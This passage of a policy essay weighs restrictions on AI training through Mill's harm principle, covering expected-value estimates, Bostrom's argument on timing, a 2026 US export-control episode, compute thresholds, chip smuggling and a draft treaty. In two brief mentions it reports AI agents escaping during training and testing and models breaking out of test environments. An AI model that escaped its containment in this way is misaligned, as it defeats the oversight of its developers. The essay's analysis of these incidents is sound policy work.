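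Suppose *p* is 1% and *L* is 8 billion lives. The expected loss is then 80 million lives. A licensing law that removes a tenth of the risk saves 8 million expected lives. If it also causes one million deaths by delaying new medicines, it is still well worth having, provided *A* is small. But if the law removes only a hundredth of the risk, it saves 800,000 expected lives and does more harm than good. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost to the delay when *e* is 1.25%.

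Two legislators can therefore agree about the danger and the harm from delay but disagree about the law, because one expects it to be much more effective than the other does. Its effectiveness, *e*, depends largely on whether other developers could carry on regardless, and can even be negative if the law gives the lead to someone more reckless.

The lives in *D* and *A* are uncertain too, so a possible cure should be discounted by its probability, just as a possible disaster is. *D* also shrinks as *p* grows, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to benefit.

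### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an unusually ambitious case for a large *D* in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that may kill him, when the disease will kill him without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

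His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years. He supposes medicine could, with superintelligence, hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

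That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would be 1 − 40/41, or 2.4%, if superintelligence added one year. Raising the average also doesn't by itself make a gamble worth taking. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this kind of caution.

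Those models also allow the launch to be delayed while researchers make the system safer. Waiting reduces the risk of disaster, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. An early launch is better when safety work is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

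Bostrom then separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence from the time between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study the system itself rather than its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then delay deployment for some months or a few years. When researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to deploy it soon if it keeps passing and to wait if it fails.

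The argument that a law slowing training imposes delay at the wrong time assumes that a developer can build the system, keep it for months and study it without losing control of it. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, before any release. If much of the danger comes before deployment, a pause after training comes too late to remove it, and the case for hurrying through training is weaker.

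Bostrom also counts only the interests of people already alive. He presents this as one perspective among several, and notes that he earlier argued very long delays could be best if future generations count too. Mill thought settlers could wrong the people who came after them, so he would presumably want future generations counted. Bostrom also assumes that nothing except superintelligence will greatly extend life. He says waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that other medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%.

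In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His reading leaves out the pause at the end, but it is fair to the many scenarios in which Bostrom would speed up development before that pause.

Bostrom's daily death toll shows how much *D* depends on what the technology would do. The law that saves 8 million expected lives would do more harm than good after 47 days if it delayed a technology that would prevent all 170,000 deaths a day. If the technology would prevent one death in a hundred, the law could delay it for almost 13 years before doing more harm than good. Nobody has shown that any system a developer could train next year would prevent all of those deaths.

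### Does delaying a cure harm the patient?

Suppose a pause delays a cancer drug by two years and a patient dies waiting for it. Some people would say the state harmed her, just as a gunman would if he stopped her surgeon from operating. Others would say the cancer killed her and she had no claim to a discovery nobody had made. If the scientist who would have found the drug had retired early, nobody would accuse him of harming her.

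The state resembles the gunman in using force against people who want to help, whereas the scientist only stops helping. But the state stops developers because their work might kill bystanders. The gunman has no such reason, since the surgeon endangers nobody outside the operating theatre.

A rights-based liberal would have to settle this dispute, since a bystander's right not to be killed may outrank a patient's hope of a cure. Mill can leave it open, because when the question is expediency, an early death reduces the general welfare whatever we call its cause. He objected to price controls because people would get worse and more expensive goods, which is also a complaint about benefits they never receive. The patient therefore counts in full under *D*. In this respect Mill gives developers a better argument than a theory of rights would.

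### A power that is easy to abuse

*A* is harder to estimate because it depends on what officials will do with a power once they have it. Mill distrusted preventive powers because an official can represent almost any freedom, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier. This is a problem for AI law because a general-purpose model does make many offences easier, from fraud to burglary, so somebody who wants to restrict such a model will always have a true reason to offer.

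The United States tried preventive control of this kind when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

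Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

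News Times reports that Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, while the Reuters reporter Freifeld writes that it cited an unacceptable risk of military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere getting the models. Both may be right, since Lutnick could have named a risk without giving evidence of it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details. The company believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said that the technique revealed only minor software flaws which other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

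Commerce reversed itself in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) still called the reversal partial in July, but according to both the department's announcement and Anthropic's, neither model needed an export licence any longer.

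The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

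Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, called the result licensing without rules. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice made approval mandatory. He also cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company had limited to a few customers at the government's request. The main problem, he wrote, was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He added, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that developers earn back their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

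Ball is not a neutral witness, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports his move to a company affected by the same policy. But officials' testimony supports much of his charge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on an assessment of the models' risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. Asked how the government could make the next developer volunteer, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If that is the alternative to volunteering, the scheme is not very voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration still had not published the framework.

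None of this proves a corrupt motive. An opinion article in Business Standard raises the possibility that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit the Pentagon's use of its technology, but also treats the security worry as serious. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true because the reasons are in a private letter and the test is secret. That uncertainty is part of *A*, because a developer that fears retaliation may keep quiet about a policy it thinks is wrong.

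The order did not restrict training, but it shows that a hurried restriction can reach far beyond its target. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, including people using the models to defend computer networks. However, the damage lasted 18 days, and the government corrected it. Despite its complaints, Anthropic said that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

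### Watching the computers

Officials can't enforce a limit on training unless they know who is using large numbers of chips. A rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 gives some idea of what finding this out involves. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China and certain other countries. Suppliers have to check who owns the immediate customer and whom it is training models for. If a data centre refuses to supply this information, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. American companies receiving chips in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, don't need a licence but must report every month.

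This burdens businesses, but it is far less intrusive than policing every home. The customers are companies renting industrial equipment, and banks already have to ask their clients similar questions. The burden would grow if the same ability came to need less computing. If developers halved the training compute for a given ability every year, a run that once needed 10,000 chips would need about ten after a decade, and inspectors would have to watch small offices and university laboratories to enforce the same limit.

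Bostrom notes that some supporters of a ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also want governments to forbid research into better AI algorithms. Inspectors would then not have to monitor ever-smaller computers, but they would have to monitor what researchers write and discuss. Mill protects freedom of thought and discussion almost absolutely, so *A* would be very large here.

### AI in the hands of the state

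A law that stops private companies from training advanced AI may leave the government as the only developer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has argued that the United States will inevitably take over the work in a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Late in *On Liberty*, Mill gave his most general objection to government action, "the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power". He imagined a country whose railways, banks, insurers and universities were all branches of the government, and thought it would be free only in name, because everyone's prospects would depend on officials. A state that alone possessed AI able to do most people's work would have more power than the government Mill imagined.

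This danger should be counted even if it is improbable, just as the danger of extinction should. Suppose a worldwide licensing authority added a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting tyranny over 8 billion people, and that people thought living under it a tenth as bad as dying. *A* would then be equivalent to 0.001 × 8 billion × 0.1, or 800,000 lives. The law saves that many if it removes a hundredth of a 1% risk of extinction, but ten times as many if it removes a tenth of that risk.

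Power could also become concentrated without state control, if one company got far ahead of everyone else. And a licensing authority does not have to build AI itself. A legislature can reduce this part of *A* by applying the same limits to public laboratories and military projects, though governments are usually reluctant to inspect their own secret work.

### Permissionless innovation and its critics

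Some writers think *D* and *A* are so reliably large that the state should not require permission at all. The American policy writer Adam Thierer calls his version of this view "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes it as an approach in which government would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards, but do little more.

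The case rests largely on history. Governments have often misjudged new technologies, and the victims of excessive caution are hard to see. The usual example is nuclear power, which regulation made so expensive that countries burned more coal and gas. Winter and Bullock accept that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. No regulator had to answer for those deaths, but one that approved an unsafe reactor would face months of public criticism. Officials therefore have a reason to underestimate *D*.

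Winter and Bullock reply that nuclear technology also shows the limits of this argument, since hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however badly governments have regulated power stations. They suspect that people who want to leave AI to the market tacitly assume it will never become very dangerous. If it does, the state will certainly intervene, and it is likely to do so harshly and badly if it has not prepared. They published this in April 2026, two months before the order to Anthropic.

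They are equally doubtful about strict rules made in advance. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. Bad rules also tend to survive once institutions have grown up around them. Their alternative, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost any amount of public money preparing for it by hiring experts, gathering information from developers and giving agencies flexible legal powers. A government could then act quickly if the danger became clear.

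Whether a legislature should wait to learn how large the danger is depends on how likely it is to find out in time. The law in the earlier example removes a tenth of the danger but causes one million deaths. It saves a net 79 million expected lives if the danger is 10% and loses a net 920,000 if the danger is 0.01%. A legislature that thinks the two equally likely expects to save about 39 million lives by acting now. If the legislature were certain to learn the answer in time, waiting would save only another 460,000, so even a 2% chance of learning too late is enough reason to act now. If it thinks the 10% figure has only a 2% chance of being right, it should wait unless the chance of learning too late is more than about 57%.

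Radical optionality suits people who doubt that the danger is large but aren't sure. It has suited them less well since the summer of 2026, when models broke out of their test environments and the chief executives of two leading developers called for limits. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may stop being enough.

They expect their plan to place a negligible burden on companies and the main expense on taxpayers. But it also relies on flexible powers, which Mill warned against, and they say little about this drawback when arguing for the plan. The Commerce Department already had a flexible power in June and used it in a way that surprised export lawyers. More expertise would probably have led to a better order, but it would not have obliged the department to publish its reasons.

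### Costs of control and costs of bad drafting

Some of these costs come with any control over training, while a better law could avoid others.

| Cost | Unavoidable? | What changes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | Yes, under a licence or pause | Deadlines for officials, and how many training runs the law covers |
| Inspection of large data centres | Yes, if the law uses a compute threshold | How low the threshold has to go |
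| Officials' discretion to refuse | Yes, under a licence | Published standards, written reasons and appeals to a court |
| Secret or unknown requirements | Mostly; some test details may have to stay secret | Public rules that apply to every developer |
| Cutting off users whom nobody meant to restrict | No | Notice, and time to comply |
| A state monopoly on advanced AI | No | Whether the law binds the government's own projects |

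Most of what went wrong in June belongs in the lower half of the table, so the episode is a better argument for a careful statute than for no control. This is especially true since officials had no statute made for the purpose and improvised with export law. But avoidable harm still counts against a law that fails to avoid it. If a legislature usually writes vague standards, or an agency usually ignores clear ones, that is a reason to expect a larger *A* from the next law.

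The more effective a law is, the worse its drafting can be while it still does more good than harm. The law that removes a tenth of a 1% danger would meet that standard despite some serious mistakes by officials, but the one that removes only a hundredth of the danger would not, even if the legislature drafted it perfectly.

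## Is a restriction pointless if others can carry on?

Even a well-drafted law can fail to reduce the danger if developers outside its reach keep training the same systems. Opponents of restricting AI often predict this, usually with China in mind. Their objection could mean that a restriction is futile, leaving third parties in the same danger as before, or that it is counterproductive, leaving them in more danger.

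Suppose a town forbids a competent chemist to make fireworks. The ban is futile if his customers buy equally dangerous fireworks from the next town, and counterproductive if they start mixing powder in their own kitchens. An opponent who calls a law futile has to show that the harm would happen anyway, at about the same time. If he calls it counterproductive, he also has to show that whatever replaces the forbidden activity is worse.

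### Mill on restraints that fail

Under Mill's principle, the only legitimate purpose of coercion is to prevent harm to others. His discussion of trade suggests that a law intended to prevent harm is still unjustified if it fails to do so. He accepts that society has authority over trade, and he doesn't accuse the governments that fixed prices of bad motives. He calls their restraints "wrong solely because they do not really produce the results" that people wanted from them. So even a developer whose training run falls within society's jurisdiction has a complete defence if it can prove that stopping the run would prevent no harm.

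Restrictions are rarely completely futile, however. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill sets out an argument for closing public gambling-houses while leaving people free to gamble in private. On this argument, the prohibition is "never effectual", because the houses can always reopen under some pretence, but they then have to operate in secret, so only people who look for them will find them. Mill thought the argument had considerable force, though he would not say whether it was strong enough to justify the prohibition.

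A law that many people evade may therefore still do some good. Gambling houses that have to hide, for example, tempt fewer passers-by. But a hidden AI training run endangers as many people as an open one and is harder to inspect.

### "Someone else will build it"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has given a version of this argument for taking part in the race to superintelligence, which is that he believes it would happen even without him. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more enthusiasm.

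The argument may help George decide what to do, but it is much weaker against a law. George can control only his own choice, while a law can stop everyone in the country from doing the work. Suppose five American companies each say that the other four would build the system anyway. All five may be right, but a law that stops them all would make each claim false. The argument then depends entirely on developers abroad or in hiding.

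The argument that others will carry on also works only for some harms. If an American developer's agents break into a hospital's network, that break-in would not have happened anyway just because a Chinese company was also training models. A rule requiring secure isolation prevents that harm whatever other countries do. The argument is strongest for dangers that arise once anyone builds a certain kind of system, as many people fear about superintelligence.

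Even then, it matters how likely another developer is to replace the restricted one, and how careful the replacement would be. Suppose the first developer to build superintelligence determines the outcome. Without state intervention, a careful developer would build it first, with a 2% chance of disaster. If the state stops that developer, a less careful rival might build it instead, and the chance of disaster would then be 5%.

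- If the rival is certain to succeed, the restriction raises the danger from 2% to 5%.
- If the rival has a 40% chance of succeeding, the danger is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, and the restriction is futile.
- If the rival has a 20% chance, the danger falls to 1%.

A developer that says it is more careful than its rivals also has to show that one of them would probably succeed. If that rival would build its own system anyway, and either system alone could cause a disaster, stopping the first developer removes one of two dangers.

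### When delay is worth having

A restriction may delay a harm even if others carry on. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think that under an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take. A follower might also slow down once it had no leader to copy.

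Delaying superintelligence can do more good than harm even if nobody uses the time to make it safer. Suppose it has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a law postpones it by six months without changing that risk. Eight billion people then have a 1% chance of gaining half a year of life, which comes to 40 million expected life-years. But the law also postpones cures. If the technology would prevent one death in a hundred, and each person saved would live another 30 years, the delay would lose about 9 million life-years, far fewer than it gains. If the technology would prevent one death in ten, the loss would be about 93 million life-years, and the law would do more harm than good.

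The case is stronger if researchers use the time to make AI safer. If their work halves the danger every two years, six months of it reduces the danger by about 16%. A 1% risk of extinction falls to 0.84%, which saves nearly 13 million lives in expectation. But whoever builds the system next has to know about the research and be willing to use it, and a Chinese developer can't use safety work that stays inside a paused American company.

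A pause can also make the eventual danger worse. If chip factories keep running and researchers keep improving algorithms while large training runs are illegal, the first run after the pause may be a much bigger step than any before it. Developers and regulators would then have less chance to learn from intermediate systems.

### A threshold that misses more each year

A law based on training compute loses some of its effect every year, because developers learn to produce the same capability with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The central estimate is nearly a threefold reduction each year. Progress could now be faster, since AI systems do some of the research.

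This table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a capability that takes 10^25 operations today.

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

At the rates assumed earlier, 10,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. If the computation needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, about 1,100 chips could produce it in that time after two years. If it falls sixfold each year, fewer than 300 could. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 300 would cost a little over $9 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

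Some capable models already fall below the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier in 2025. That October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. If that gap still holds, a ban on training a system as capable as last year's best would accomplish very little, because people abroad can already download one.

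The threshold still has some use, because it covers anyone who uses more than 10^25 operations to train a system beyond all existing ones. How much the erosion matters depends on the harm. A fixed threshold can remain useful for years if the danger comes from unprecedented systems. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to keep falling, and each reduction brings more developers under the law.

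### Chips that reach China anyway

American export controls on AI chips provide the best evidence of how much hardware gets past a restriction. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is estimated undetected smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) earlier put the figure for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, but thought it could have been as low as 10,000.

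Customs records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can trace only a small part of such sums to individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total.

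A criminal case from October 2026 illustrates the method. Federal prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he allegedly told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, which needed no licence, and then had freight companies send them on to China. In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty, according to *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* (NDTV Profit).

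If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China has enough smuggled hardware for 66 groups of 10,000 chips, though probably not in convenient clusters. This doesn't make the controls futile, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more hardware, at lower prices, if the trade had been legal.

The world's AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of it. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies that the smuggled chips make up only about 3%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 75% of the world total is in the United States. An American law on training would therefore apply to most of the hardware, at least until companies moved their chips abroad.

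### Genome editing and encryption

Restrictions on heritable genome editing, which changes a child's genes in a way the child can pass on, have mostly held. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Apart from a third child in the same experiment, no further births of gene-edited children had been confirmed by 2025. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions.

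American export controls on encryption failed. For much of the 1990s the government let companies export software freely only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher using spare computers took eight days to find one. Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption themselves. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government abandoned most of the controls in January 2000.

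The encryption policy was also partly counterproductive. Many programs kept the weak export version as an option long after anyone needed it. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using it, which exposed Americans the policy was meant to protect.

Embryo editing is easier to restrict than encryption was, partly because it requires a laboratory, a fertility clinic and parents, and a birth is hard to conceal indefinitely. Encryption required only a programmer and an ordinary computer, and anyone could copy the result for free. The incentives also differed. Few parents need genome editing, since doctors can usually screen embryos for inherited diseases, whereas every bank and online shop wanted strong encryption.

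Like genome editing, training a record-breaking model takes physical resources, in this case thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But once the developer publishes the parameters, the model spreads as easily as encryption software. The incentives are also closer to those for encryption, since the first company or country to build a much more capable system might gain a great deal. Genome editing therefore gives some reason to expect that regulators can detect violations, but little reason to assume that few people will want to commit them.

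### A draft treaty against superintelligence

If much of the danger comes from developers abroad, the obvious answer is an agreement that covers them too. The one that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin with the United States and China and aim to include every country. It would divide training runs into three groups:

- Above 10^24 operations, no one could train a model, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
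- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and could use only approved techniques.
- Below 10^22, anyone could train without permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of existing models. This is partly a concession, because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw the ones they published.

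States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor it. Scher and colleagues say 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations. At that rate, the chips would need about a hundred weeks to reach 10^24, so small unmonitored clusters would be a slow way to cheat. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would otherwise weaken the thresholds, as the table shows. States would check compliance with the research rules through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

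Smuggled chips are the hardest part of this plan, because their owners have already hidden them from one government. If China kept 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate, or 6,600 chips, outside the declared facilities and could network them properly, they would perform 10^24 operations in under five days. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the hidden chips, or detect such a project through its electricity use or its staff.

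Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that member states might then have to use military force. It argues that force would rarely be necessary, because no leader who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would want to build it. The page concedes that a reckless government might try if it thought there was a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction. Many experts think the odds are at least that favourable, so a treaty should not depend on every government believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

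Mill opposed sending an expedition to stop polygamy among the Mormons, partly because the outsiders who wanted to intervene had "no part or concern in it". People whom a foreign training run might kill clearly do have a concern in it, so Mill's objection would not protect the developer's government from intervention. Expediency is a more serious obstacle, because war with a nuclear-armed country could kill more people than the treaty was likely to save. The page cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

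Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and that they can't easily predict whether it would prevent secret projects. They also point out that states have accepted similar inspections under earlier arms treaties, but that this doesn't prove inspections would work for AI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. A similar record would be a great success for a treaty meant to slow AI development, but a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would fail if anyone built it even once.

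### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in September 2026, to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they also promise a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The dialogue's American title therefore doesn't mean it is about systems more capable than people.

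The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit, President Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they did agree humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It also reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US government had tightened its chip controls again three days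 before the summit.

None of this limits training in either country, and China's domestic rules wouldn't either. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for some public services, but exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A Chinese company could train a dangerous model for internal use without falling under them. Xi's support for coordination is encouraging, but he has not had to accept a limit that would burden Chinese developers. The incident channel is still useful, because Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with steps that improve transparency and trust.

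### Going first

An American legislature that wanted a worldwide limit could pass a law that took effect only when China and other leading countries adopted the same one. Mill would have little objection to this, because the law would restrain nobody until it could work. But such a law would put little pressure on other governments, and each could wait for the others to act first.

Alternatively, the legislature could restrain its own developers immediately and end the restriction if other countries did not follow by a fixed date. It would then be justifying the restriction partly by its influence on other countries. Suppose a worldwide limit would save 8 million expected lives, while an American pause would save none by itself and would cause 100,000 deaths by slowing medical research. The pause would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a worldwide limit by more than 1.25 percentage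 points. Mill could accept that reasoning, since the purpose would still be to prevent harm, but he would want evidence that going first made agreement more likely. Going first might make agreement less likely if other governments saw a chance to overtake the United States.

Some historical cases support restricting an activity before other countries do. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited these chemicals internationally. It also renounced biological weapons in 1969, and other states agreed to a ban in 1972. But that ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. A legislature that restricts its developers first should therefore make keeping the restriction depend on what inspectors can confirm in other countries,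 not only on whether their governments have signed an agreement.

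## Should the restriction be a licence, a ban or something lighter?

A legislature that decides to restrict AI training still has to choose how strict to be. Mill considers a similar choice for poisons and alcohol in chapter V of *On Liberty*, comparing measures from a warning label to prohibition.

### Poisons, public houses and violent drinkers

Mill would let the state ban poisons if people used them only for murder, but people also need them for innocent and useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. He also opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because honest buyers would always pay more and sometimes couldn't get the poison at all. He prefers a label, which no buyer could reasonably object to, and a register. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the purpose the buyer gave. If the buyer had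 no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These steps would take an honest customer a few minutes and would leave evidence against a poisoner.

When a product has good uses and sellers can't tell which customers are dangerous, the law should burden everyone lightly and make misuse easy to trace, for example with a register of buyers. But a register deters only people who fear the police will catch them afterwards.

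Mill is stricter with people who sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, because crimes are especially likely to start there. He would restrict the trade to people "of known or vouched-for respectability of conduct" and regulate opening hours so that the authorities can keep watch. They could withdraw the licence if the keeper's "connivance or incapacity" repeatedly led to breaches of the peace. But he would not let them limit the number of public houses to reduce temptation. Glod explains in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle* that the licence is meant to keep public order, not to save workers from their own imprudence. An authority may therefore choose who carries on a risky trade, but only on grounds of danger to others.

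Mill wants a man once convicted of violence while drunk to be placed under a restriction "personal to himself", with a heavier sentence if he offends again. A person's record can justify a restriction that would be unjust for everybody.

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg discusses licensing as a way to control activities that are safe when some people do them and dangerous when others do. Driving is an example. A ban would stop careful drivers, and having no restrictions would let reckless ones kill people, so the state tests applicants first. Licensing only works if the test measures what makes a driver dangerous.

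Mill's cases, together with his distrust of preventive powers, suggest four tests for choosing an instrument:

- Can anyone tell the safe cases from the dangerous ones beforehand?
- Could people stop or repair the harm once it had begun?
- Would a lighter measure prevent as much harm?
- Could someone independent review a refusal?

### When a licence is better than a ban

An invented example shows why it matters how well a licensing authority can tell safe training runs from dangerous ones. Suppose developers propose 100 runs, two of which would cause a disaster. The authority refuses 80% of the dangerous runs and mistakenly refuses 10% of the safe ones, so on average it stops 1.6 dangerous runs and 9.8 safe ones. Let *V* be the value of a safe run and *H* the harm from a dangerous one.

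- Licensing is better than no control if the harm it prevents exceeds the value it loses: 1.6*H* > 9.8*V*, so *H* must be more than about 6*V*.
- Licensing is better than a ban if the 88.2 safe runs it permits are worth more than the harm from the 0.4 dangerous runs it misses: 88.2*V* > 0.4*H*, so *H* must be less than about 220*V*.

The next table repeats the calculation for less accurate authorities, which still refuse 10% of safe runs.

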